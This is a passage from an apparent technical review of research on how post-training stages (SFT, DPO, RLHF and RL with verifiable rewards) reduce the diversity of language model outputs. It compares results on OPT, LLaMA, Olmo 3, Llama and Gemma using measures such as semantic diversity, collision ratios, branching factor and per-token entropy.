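RLHF removed at least two-thirds of the diversity among responses to the same prompt at every OPT model size. The loss of diversity across different prompts was small, and there was none at the largest size. LLaMA 7B also showed only a small loss across prompts. Kirk and colleagues nevertheless regard this loss as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style regardless of the input. The OPT figures suggest that this effect is weak, at least for summaries, where the post being summarized largely determines the content.

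RLHF can narrow a model's output even when the reward model is poor. For the smallest OPT models, with 125 and 350 million parameters, the reward models identified the summary people preferred with about 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. RLHF still cut within-prompt diversity by 70 per cent or more, so a fall in diversity is not evidence that a model has learned what people like.

The researchers also tried best-of-N sampling, which uses the reward model without any further training. The SFT model writes 16 summaries of a post, and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Summaries chosen this way varied about as much from post to post as ordinary SFT summaries, or slightly more. The reward model's scoring alone therefore can't explain the loss of diversity across prompts in LLaMA.

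Kirk and colleagues trained models with a KL penalty strength (beta) of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that higher values gave less diversity within prompts and generally worse summaries. They had expected a stronger penalty to preserve more diversity. The result is hard to reconcile with the theoretical optimum, which moves back towards the SFT model as beta rises. The researchers offer no explanation, but the trained models had probably not reached that optimum.

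### What RLHF gained, and where the loss did not appear

RLHF reduced variety but improved the summaries. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's summaries with reference summaries, and the RLHF model won more often than the SFT model. It also won more often on news articles, although training had used only Reddit posts. Both models did worse on news than on Reddit, by similar amounts, so RLHF improved summaries of both without making the model more robust to the change in material.

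A small check with human raters makes the result on news less certain. On 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24 per cent of the time and the SFT summary only 8 per cent of the time. Two human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the raters showed no preference for RLHF over SFT on this unfamiliar material.

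The evidence that RLHF generalizes better than SFT is stronger in the other task, following instructions. The models for this task came from AlpacaFarm, an earlier project that also started from LLaMA 7B. On instructions with several connected steps, which differed most from the training data, the RLHF model's performance fell much less than the SFT model's. On an easier set of unfamiliar instructions, both models' performance fell by about the same amount.

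In early tests on this second task, however, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the problem was their diversity measures, which other researchers had designed for outputs of about a sentence. The AlpacaFarm replies were much longer, and the RLHF model's were the longest.

Another possible reason is the training data. The AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If those answers were alike, the SFT model would have learned to give less varied answers, leaving less diversity for a second round of RLHF to remove. Kirk and colleagues did not test this, but the Olmo 3 results show a similar pattern.

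### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3's developers trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model in three different ways, which let Karouzos and colleagues compare 13 saved models, including the base.

The Think line learns to write out its reasoning before answering. Two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated its SFT examples. DPO followed, then RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

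The Instruct models answer directly. They branch off from the Think line after SFT and go through SFT again, on about 2.2 million examples without written reasoning from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. They then go through their own DPO stage, with about 260,000 pairs, and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

The six models in the RL-Zero line skip SFT and DPO. Their developers applied RL with verifiable rewards directly to the base model, using rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

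Karouzos and colleagues gave each model 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and open conversation. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. For the Think models, the researchers deleted the reasoning and compared only the final answers.

The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

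| Line | SFT | DPO | RL with verifiable rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO column isolates the effect of preference tuning. Both finished models show about two-thirds less diversity than the base model. In the Think line, almost all of that loss occurred before preference tuning began, while in the Instruct line, DPO accounted for about a third of it. Comparing only the base and finished models might therefore wrongly suggest that preference tuning was responsible for the whole loss.

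The averages combine very different results across tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 63 points on CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, and 53 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO added 21 points and reinforcement learning then removed 37. Karouzos and colleagues attribute that drop to the reward, which favours whichever correct method is already most common.

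The RL-Zero models kept their variety partly because they changed so little. On GSM8K, they answered between 50 and 61 per cent of problems correctly on a single attempt, close to the base model's 56 per cent and far below the Think model's 93 per cent. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected, since they received no reward for stories. The kind of reward also mattered. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity, while one rewarded for working code kept 88 per cent.

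### How SFT data affect what DPO removes

A model that imitates its SFT examples also learns how much they vary. The Think line's examples came from two models that had already been post-trained. If those models tended to solve a problem in the same way, a model that imitated them well would too, so some of the diversity lost at SFT may be narrowing inherited from them. The Think line lost more diversity at SFT than the Instruct line did on 13 of the 15 tasks.

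When a model still produces several kinds of summary, DPO makes the less preferred kinds rarer. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO changes a model little if its output has already narrowed, because the preferred and rejected replies both resemble what the model would write anyway. The two replies then differ little, so the updates are small.

This can only be part of the explanation. DPO removed about 37 per cent of the diversity that the Instruct line had left after SFT. If it had removed the same share from the Think line, the loss would have been about 14 points instead of 4. Small updates might explain the rest, but the researchers did not measure them. The two lines also used different preference data. The Instruct pairs included multi-turn conversations and comparisons judged by a GPT model, so the Instruct line's SFT data may not be the only reason DPO had a larger effect there.

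DPO's effect on quality also varied by task. The table compares the Instruct model just before and after DPO, which isolates the effect of preference tuning. For summaries, quality is the share that an AI judge preferred to a reference summary; for stories, the share it preferred to the base model's; and for mathematics, accuracy.

| Task | Diversity before DPO | Diversity after DPO | Quality before DPO | Quality after DPO |
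|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.223 | 0.075 | 20% | 95% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.282 | 0.083 | 52% | 94% |
| Reddit summaries | 0.268 | 0.202 | 72% | 70% |
| Stories | 0.276 | 0.225 | 93% | 97% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.105 | 0.141 | 73% | 77% |
| Algebra | 0.132 | 0.071 | 56% | 51% |
| Geometry | 0.179 | 0.096 | 27% | 23% |

For the news summaries, the largest losses of variety came with very large gains in quality, as scored by an AI judge. In algebra and geometry, DPO removed almost half the variety and accuracy fell slightly, though reinforcement learning later raised algebra accuracy to 71 per cent. A loss of diversity is therefore not a reliable sign of better quality, even within one training stage of one model.

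### Removing the reasoning

The Think models might give similar answers because they all work through a problem in the same format. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so the model went straight to its answer.

On most tasks, skipping the reasoning made the answers worse without making them more varied. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K, 28 on algebra, and 32 on both geometry and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The researchers conclude that the narrowing comes from what the model has learned rather than the format it answers in. On this view, reasoning helps the model avoid mistakes in carrying out its usual approach but doesn't change which approach it takes.

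The paper says that removing the reasoning never restored diversity, but its scores show an exception for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 0.092 to 0.167 on XSum. On the other 12 tasks, average diversity stayed at about 0.118.

The summaries also got much worse. Without reasoning, the share of the Think model's CNN and Daily Mail summaries that the AI judge preferred to the references fell from 98 per cent to 50 per cent. The added variety may therefore come largely from poor summaries. The Think models had also never trained with an empty reasoning section, so the unfamiliar prompt may partly explain their behaviour. Because the researchers compared only final answers, they can't say whether the reasoning itself had become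 less varied.

### More varied words, more similar meanings

Semantic diversity fell in both finished models, but variety in wording often rose, and not only for stories. On PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested social and political questions, the length-adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.74 for the finished Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.41 to 0.09.

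Sixteen replies can make the same argument in the same order with different words, which gives a high n-gram score and a low semantic one. The n-gram score also pools all 16 replies, so repetition within one reply lowers it as much as repetition between replies. Base models sometimes repeat themselves at low temperatures, which may be one reason they score so low on long texts. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, its n-gram score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36.

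The pattern has exceptions. On GSM8K, the Think model's wording became less varied too, and the score fell from 0.45 to 0.32. Reinforcement learning also made wording more uniform on nearly every task.

The results differ again for logical diversity, which is 0 when the replies imply each other and above 1 when they contradict each other more often than they imply each other. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95. The Think model therefore stayed above 1, even though the embeddings of its replies were close together. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether its contradictions reflected different opinions or just inconsistency.

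### Removed errors and lost correct answers

Some narrowing is just the removal of mistakes. A model that gives the right answer half the time and various wrong answers otherwise will score as more diverse than one that is always right. To separate this effect from a loss of variety in good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable results, first among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. Training has mainly removed errors if diversity falls only among all outputs, but the model has lost variety in its good answers if diversity falls as much among the correct ones.

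The researchers estimate that narrowing among correct outputs accounts for 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, where the model follows formatting instructions. Their estimate is 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for MBPP (a set of short programming tasks) and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval.

The exact shares are uncertain. For the finished Think model on MBPP, the published scores fall by 0.202 among all outputs and 0.132 among correct ones, a share of about 65 per cent. The same calculation gives about 95 per cent for IFEval and 70 per cent for GSM8K. The tasks keep the same order, but more of the loss is among correct answers. The comparison also covers different problems for different models, because it includes only problems that a model answered correctly at least twice. The base model's score therefore probably comes from easier problems.

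The base model's correct answers to GSM8K had little variety to begin with. On average, it got between eight and nine of its 16 attempts right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7. The Think model got about 15 right, with a Vendi score of 1.3.

For code, the result again depends on the measure. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of correct programs by breaking each one into its nested parts and counting how many parts two programs shared. On the programming test MBPP, the finished Think model's correct programs were much more alike in structure than the base model's, with the average distance between programs falling from 0.93 to 0.59. On HumanEval, another programming test, they were only slightly more alike, with the distance falling from 0.59 to 0.53.

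### When voting helps

Varied answers are useful if someone can combine them. In majority voting, a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. This works when correct attempts agree and wrong ones differ from each other. It helps little when a model's attempts at a question are either all correct or all wrong.

With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 per cent, still well below the 93 per cent the Think model reached without voting. Voting added only 0.4 points to the Think model's accuracy. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this small gain to the similarity of the Think model's answers, but a model that is right 93 per cent of the time also has little room to improve.

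Comparing models with equal accuracy is more informative. On algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49 per cent right on a single attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as diverse. Voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

Which finished model did better on HumanEval also depended on the number of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the Think model solved 88 per cent of the problems and the Instruct model solved 81 per cent. With 16 attempts, the Think model solved 96 per cent and the Instruct model solved 98 per cent.

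Voting can also make answers worse. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. If a model gives the misconception more often than any other answer, voting selects it and discards the occasional correct answer. Voting lowered the Think model's accuracy from 8.6 to 6.9 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as narrowing that amplifies an error.

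Their figures don't show that narrowing caused it, though. Voting also lowered the base model's accuracy, from 10.0 to 8.6 per cent. The largest fall, from 12.2 to 8.2 per cent, was in an RL-Zero model that had kept almost all its diversity on this task. Voting lowers accuracy whenever the most common answer is wrong, however varied the others are. A clearer harmful effect of narrowing is that repeated attempts became less likely to include a correct answer. In 16 attempts, the base model gave at least one correct answer to 28.5 per cent of the questions and the Think model to 19.3 per cent.

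### How far the Olmo results apply

All 13 models belong to one family and have 7 billion parameters, so larger models or models trained with other developers' methods may lose diversity at different stages. The Think and Instruct lines are also not independent, because the Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT. The Instruct line's loss of 38 points is a loss of 62 followed by a recovery of 24, evidently because further SFT on broader data restored some variety. Nobody knows how diverse the Instruct line would have been if it had started from the base model.

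The developers also changed several things from one line to the other, including the number of sources, the use of written reasoning and the preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw SFT examples from many different models, which is sensible given their results, but they did not train a model to test this. Both lines ended with about the same diversity, so broader SFT data may only have postponed the loss.

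Sampling temperature had a much smaller effect on diversity than SFT. The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model to make the comparison fair, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The lower temperature reduced the base model's semantic diversity by about 11 per cent.

Earlier studies of other models linked the loss of diversity to different stages. According to Karouzos and colleagues, one found the steepest drop at DPO in story writing, another found it at SFT in reasoning tasks, and a third found that SFT had little effect. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* has been read as evidence that the reward stage reduces diversity in creative tasks. These results need not conflict if the loss at each stage depends on the data and on how much variety the model has left.

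The choice of preference-tuning method may also matter less than the data used alongside it. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five such methods on summarization and helpful question answering, using test material from a different domain than the training material. It also tested ways of adapting the models to the new domain, such as SFT on examples from it and pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels new examples for training. Pseudo-labelling greatly reduced the loss of performance in the new domain. In their later paper on Olmo 3, the same researchers summarize the study as finding that the adaptation strategy mattered more than the tuning objective.

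### Fine-tuning that restores diversity

If SFT copies the variety of its examples, training a narrow model on examples from many different people should make it more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tests this using the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For answers with probabilities p(a), it is C(p) = Σ p(a)². If people split evenly between two answers, two randomly chosen people agree half the time. If a model gives those answers 90 and 10 per cent of the time, two of its answers match 82 per cent of the time. Dividing the model's 0.82 by the human 0.5 gives a collision ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model varies less than people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies more, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

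The paper proves that the two collision probabilities can't differ by much if the model fits the human answers closely:

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's. The proof treats a collision probability as the average, over pairs of answers, of a score that is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Two such averages can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Since each pair consists of two independent answers, that divergence is twice the one for single answers, so the collision probabilities differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence. For example, a single-answer KL divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of at most 0.1.

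SFT lowers this divergence because its average loss equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant that depends only on the data. With enough examples and a good fit, the model's diversity must therefore approach that of the data. This guarantee is useful only for short answers. In long ones, small errors at each token add up until the limit exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the model's diversity.

SFT on few examples can reduce diversity even if its errors have no consistent direction. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and training on small samples gives a 70–30 split, with either answer equally likely to come out ahead. The average over many runs is correct, but two answers sampled from the same model match with probability 0.58 instead of 0.5. Systematic errors can raise or lower diversity. In tests on artificial languages with known probabilities, small models trained from scratch produced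 output that was too diverse with the least data and not diverse enough with most larger amounts.

The researchers then tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, on three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question with a list of answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied much less than those of real respondents. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a median ratio close to 1.

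Fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples of real people's answers brought all four models within 10 per cent of the human level on every survey. The distribution of answers also became more accurate, so the models did not just spread their probability more evenly. Smaller datasets sometimes moved a model further from the human level. On the General Social Survey, the ratio for Qwen3.5-2B rose from 0.99 to 2.22 before returning to about 1.

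The researchers had each of four models write 32 programs for each of 2,647 coding problems and compared their structure with that of programs people had submitted. Both Qwen models were over-dispersed, meaning they varied more than people did, while both Gemma models varied less. The median ratios of model to human variation ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four closer to 1. All four had already been through post-training and the researchers did not test their base models, so these results don't show which stage had made them too uniform or too varied.

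## Entropy per token and the efficiency of tuned models

Comparing finished outputs shows that they have become more alike, but it doesn't show where in a reply the alternatives disappear. Measuring entropy at each token can show where. Two groups at the University of Chicago have measured it and reached conclusions that sound opposed. One finds that tuned models have far fewer ways to continue a text, and the other finds that they turn their remaining uncertainty into more varied content.

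### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, treat text generation as a tree. If every fork had B equally likely branches and every reply were N tokens long, the tree would have Bᴺ possible replies. Real trees are irregular, so the researchers take the effective number of complete replies and find the B that would give the same number. This is the branching factor:

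B = exp(H / N)

H is the total entropy of the reply. A branching factor of 1 means each next token is certain, and a factor of 2 means the choice at each token is, on average, as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

They estimated it by drawing 50 replies to each prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. For short replies, they added up the exact entropy at every token. For long ones, they used the average of −log p over the sampled tokens, which approaches the same value as the text gets longer. Fifty replies miss many rare branches, so the estimates are lower bounds.

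The study mainly compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and also checked OLMo 2 and Qwen3-4B. The tasks included exam questions, stories, news articles, text that had to avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings. The base models' branching factors were typically two to five times those of the tuned models. The gap was widest at the start of a reply, where it could be as large as 12 versus 1.2. If those factors held for five tokens, the base model would have about 250,000 equally likely openings and the tuned model about 2.5.

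Post-training affected a model's branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. Most of these comparisons cover post-training as a whole, so they don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. In one open training pipeline where the researchers could test each stage, SFT lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference tuning then lowered it only to 2.17. In the larger OLMo 2 model, however, DPO had more effect than SFT.

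A single average also doesn't show where the branching occurs. A model that chooses between two tokens and then between two more has the same branching factor, 2, as a model that chooses among four tokens and then has no choice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding measurements by position where more detail is needed. They also computed the branching factor every five tokens so that differences in reply length wouldn't distort their comparisons.

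### Why branching falls along a reply

In most cases, the branching factor fell as the reply got longer, in both base and tuned models. It fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens, which gives the model no topic to follow.

To find out why the branching factor declines, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's reply with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then generally declined again, in both base and tuned models. They conclude that the decline comes mainly from a model conditioning on its own earlier output, while post-training lowers the overall level and makes the early decline steeper. Unexpected news had a similar effect to random tokens. In a scenario about a warehouse robot delivering a package, the branching factor was higher after a message that a cart blocked the corridor than after one that all was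 going to plan. This effect was smallest in the most heavily tuned models.

The sampling settings may explain some of the decline that Yang and colleagues measured. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that entropy in web text sampled from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1, fell at lower temperatures and rose at higher ones. A run of likely tokens makes the model more certain about what follows. Yang and colleagues used a top-p of 0.9, which excludes unlikely tokens and so could have lowered entropy in the same way.

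Entropy can also rise again toward the end of an answer. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a study of RL with verifiable rewards, found a U-shaped pattern, with high entropy at the start and end of answers. It links the rise at the end to uncertainty in the reasoning.

### Sampling settings and long reasoning

If a tuned model has few plausible next tokens, changing the temperature or top-p should make little difference. Yang and colleagues tested this on 200 science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table shows accuracy under a restrictive setting (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9) and under the loosest one (temperature 1.0, no top-p limit). The last model is a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to write long reasoning before it answers.

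| Model | Cautious | Loosest | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10% |

The tuned 70B model was almost unaffected, which also affects how much a tester can learn by varying these settings. But the tuned 8B model lost a fifth of its accuracy, slightly more than the 70B base model did. Tuning made each model less sensitive than its base version, but a small tuned model can still be quite sensitive.

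The researchers expected long reasoning to make answers more stable because the final answer comes late in the text, where few alternatives remain. The DeepSeek models had lower branching factors than ordinary tuned models, even over the same number of tokens, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Their scores also varied less between repeated trials. Among the 70B models, the standard deviation for single answers was 14.3 for the reasoning model, 16.4 for the ordinary tuned model and 27.8 for the base model.

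Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this consistency, but that is true only among models of the same size. The 8B and 70B DeepSeek models both had a branching factor of 1.23 in this test, but the smaller model's standard deviation was 27.1, nearly twice the larger one's. The 70B base and tuned models had branching factors of 1.31 and 1.28, a tiny difference compared with the gap in their consistency.

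In another test, the researchers cut off the 8B reasoning model's answers at the 25th or 200th token and had the same model sample a new continuation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and they concluded that generation locks into one path, so that branching late leads to errors. But if the sampling settings are the same, resampling the rest of a model's own answer is equivalent to sampling an ordinary answer, so average accuracy should not change. The drop suggests that something else differed, such as the settings or the choice of openings, which makes the test weak evidence for lock-in.

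### How a few words can narrow a base model

Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that post-training lowers the branching factor mainly by changing the opening words, rather than by changing how a model continues every text. This would work if the base model already becomes predictable after an opening like "Sure".

One test used a method called nudging. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each reply, but whenever its most likely next token had a low probability, Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these words came near the beginning of the reply. The base model's branching factor then fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. The Instruct model was far smaller than the base model, so the effect probably doesn't come from the Instruct model being more capable.

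Outside text does not always narrow a model's output, since random tokens widened it. Text like a tuned assistant's did narrow the base model's output, but the helper supplied that text exactly where the base model was most uncertain, which directly removed some of the points where the output could have varied most. A stricter test would give the base model one fixed opening and no further help. The result supports the idea that base models contain predictable, assistant-like continuations, but it doesn't show that a changed opening accounts for all of the narrowing.

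Evidence on planning supports the same conclusion. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) examined 13 tasks on which the tuned version of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, chose a later part of its answer in advance. The base version solved only seven of them, but in many cases it also planned ahead. On one number-sequence problem, both versions planned towards the correct next symbol, and the base version also planned towards a wrong one. Tuning seems to have strengthened one of the plans the base version already had.

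### Total entropy and the length of a reply

The branching factor is an average per token, so it doesn't measure how many tokens a reply has. Cheng and colleagues argue that the tree's size also depends on its depth, since a narrow tree can have as many leaves as a wide one if it is deep enough. Their alternative, canopy entropy, adds up the entropy at every token of a reply, counting stopping as one of the options, and averages the totals over many replies.

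They prove that this equals the joint entropy of a reply's length and content:

H(N, Y) = H(N) + H(Y | N)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the length N, and the second is the uncertainty about the text Y once the length is known. A 100-token reply with an entropy of 2 per token has a total of 200. A 300-token reply with an entropy of only 0.8 per token has a total of 240, which is higher because the reply is longer.

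Cheng and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story writing. For each task they used 100 prompts and drew 100 replies to each, sampling at temperature 1 from the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The branching factor was lower in the tuned model in all 12 comparisons, by between 6 per cent (Qwen on mathematics) and 82 per cent (Gemma on sentence completion). Total entropy was also lower in ten of them, and both exceptions were in story writing.

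The table gives the story results. "Options per token" is a variant of the branching factor that weights every token equally, so longer replies count for more. Dividing the total entropy by the logarithm of the options per token gives the lengths.

| Model | Options per token, base | Options per token, tuned | Approximate length, base | Approximate length, tuned | Change in total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
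| Gemma 3 12B | 7.98 | 2.22 | 330 tokens | 1,120 tokens | +29% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.57 | 2.28 | 350 tokens | 550 tokens | +2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.40 | 2.93 | 660 tokens | 440 tokens | −64% |

Gemma's entropy per token fell by a factor of about 2.6, but its stories became more than three times as long. Llama's stories became shorter as well as more predictable, so both changes reduced the total entropy per story.

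The increase for Gemma depends on how many tokens are counted. Counting only the 100 most likely tokens misses more of a base model's entropy than a tuned model's, because base models spread more probability over unlikely tokens. When Cheng and colleagues counted the top 5,000, Gemma's increase shrank to 4.4 per cent, with a standard error of 6.8, and Qwen's small increase became a fall of 25 per cent.

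The base models' replies were also short partly because the models misunderstood the prompts. Given a prompt asking for a creative solution to a student's problem, base Gemma continued with a remark about how the answer would be graded. Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five examples in each prompt. The base models' replies became longer, because they often went on to write further questions and answers, and the tuned models' replies became shorter, because they copied the short examples. With these prompts, tuning lowered total entropy in all 12 comparisons, including by 46 per cent for Gemma's stories. A longer reply can offset lower branching, but whether it does depends heavily on the prompt.

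### What "efficiency" means

Cheng and colleagues also claim that tuned models convey information more efficiently, by which they mean two separate things.

Tuned models' longer replies stay informative. For each prompt, the researchers calculated the correlation between a reply's length and its entropy per token. A negative correlation means that longer replies are more predictable, as when a base model begins to repeat itself. Tuning raised the correlation in 11 of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen on coding, it rose from −0.41 to 0.61. For stories it rose less, from −0.24 to −0.13 for Llama and from −0.17 to about zero for Gemma. These tuned models' longer stories were therefore less redundant than before, but no more informative per token than their shorter ones. With five examples in the prompt, the correlation rose in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

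"Informative" here means hard to predict, whether or not a reader learns anything. A long proof could have high entropy because the model explores several useful approaches, or because it is no longer following a coherent argument. The correlation can't distinguish these cases, and the study did not measure whether the replies were correct or liked.

The second claim is that tuned models convert entropy into differences of meaning more efficiently than base models do. Cheng and colleagues measured the average embedding distance between the 100 replies to each prompt, then regressed this distance on entropy per token, adjusting for length, task, prompt and model family. The slope was 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for tuned ones, nearly three times as steep.

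These slopes give the change in the logarithm of D / (1 − D), where D is the semantic diversity, for a rise of one standard deviation in entropy per token. Starting from a diversity of 0.20, such a rise would take a base model to about 0.33 and a tuned model to about 0.65. One reason might be that much of a base model's entropy comes from interchangeable wording or irrelevant continuations, while more of a tuned model's entropy comes from uncertainty about what to say.

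The slope remained steeper in several checks, though by varying amounts. It was 2.8 times as steep with the Vendi score in place of average distance, 5.2 times as steep with five examples in each prompt, and only 1.7 times as steep when another AI model judged which replies meant the same thing. Adjusting for length was sensible, but replies of similar length can still differ in diversity. In their study of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that replies to GSM8K and TruthfulQA were about equally long, at 137 and 142 words, but had average semantic diversity of 0.128 and 0.262.

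Despite their steep slope, tuned models generally have less semantic diversity than base models with the same entropy per token. The same regression gives them a lower baseline, by 0.325 on the logarithmic scale. Leaving aside the length terms, the fitted lines cross about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average entropy per token. Tuned models are predicted to be less diverse below that point, where nearly all their results lie. They also have much lower entropy, which reduces their diversity further. "Sensitivity" might be a better name for the finding, since the meaning of a tuned model's replies changes more when the model becomes less certain.

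Cheng and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. They compared finished instruct models with base models, so SFT, preference tuning or other reinforcement learning could each have produced the steeper slope. They presented the work at the ICML machine learning conference as *Preference Alignment Improves Information Conveyance in Language Models*, although they had measured the combined effect of all the tuning stages rather than preference tuning alone.

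### Topics fixed before the first token

The branching factor drops most at the start of a reply, when the topic may already be largely settled. G. and Lindsey gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. For all eight prompts, the tuned model covered fewer topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of the replies.

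They then tested what happens when the reply starts on a different topic. For the food prompt, they began the reply with "Haggis is" and let the model continue. For comparison, they used the same opening after a prompt that asked about haggis. In every domain, the tuned model's later tokens had higher entropy after the open prompt than after the specific one. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a topic that was still undecided.

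An unlikely opening might raise entropy because it is surprising, even if the model had no topic stored. A third experiment gives better evidence of a stored topic. G. and Lindsey asked the tuned model to answer an open prompt and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After the model had answered freely, they replaced its internal record of the prompt with the record of a prompt about a different topic. In all eight domains, this could make the model wrongly report that someone else had written its opening. The model's record of the prompt therefore seems to include the topic it is going to write about, and the model can compare that topic with what it wrote.

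Tuned models also have low entropy only on some text. For the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy per token was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web text. Each of five tuned models had lower entropy on its own replies than on those of the other four. The base version of Llama did not show this difference. In Olmo 3 32B, the difference appeared only in the assistant's turns after SFT and extended to other formats after DPO. A branching factor measured on an assistant's own replies therefore describes the model in the setting where its entropy is lowest.

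Some of the drop in entropy at the first token comes from format. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that on short factual questions, tuned models start the answer with their first token, while base models write filler first, so the first token serves a different purpose in each. The same paper reports how well simple classifiers could predict, from a model's internal state before it had written anything, whether its answer would be correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.61 to 0.87 for tuned models and 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama base models. Tuned models thus have more information related to the answer's correctness before they begin writing.

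### First-token entropy during reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence on early tokens compares base models with finished ones. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) isolates the effect of training against a reward model. Tomihari took a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that had already been through SFT and trained it with GRPO on scores from an existing reward model. The entropy of the first token depends only on the prompt, so it allows a fair comparison between versions of the model that would write different replies.

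First-token entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning, and the replies became more similar in meaning and style. After one round of training, first-token entropy averaged 1.516 for the high-reward half of the data and 2.439 for the low-reward half. Tomihari concludes that entropy fell because the model grew more confident on high-reward examples, though easy prompts might have had both higher rewards and lower entropy from the start.

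A language model computes its next-token probabilities from lists of numbers called features. Tomihari's explanation is that these features are quite similar even for unrelated texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia, so when training rewards a token in one context, part of the update makes that token more likely in many others. Since the model is trained on its own samples, this tends to make tokens that were already likely even more likely.

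The gain in reward partly reflects this concentration. When Tomihari took the best of several replies from each model, the SFT model's reward came closer to the preference-tuned model's as the number of replies grew. The SFT model could already produce many of the high-scoring replies, but needed more attempts.

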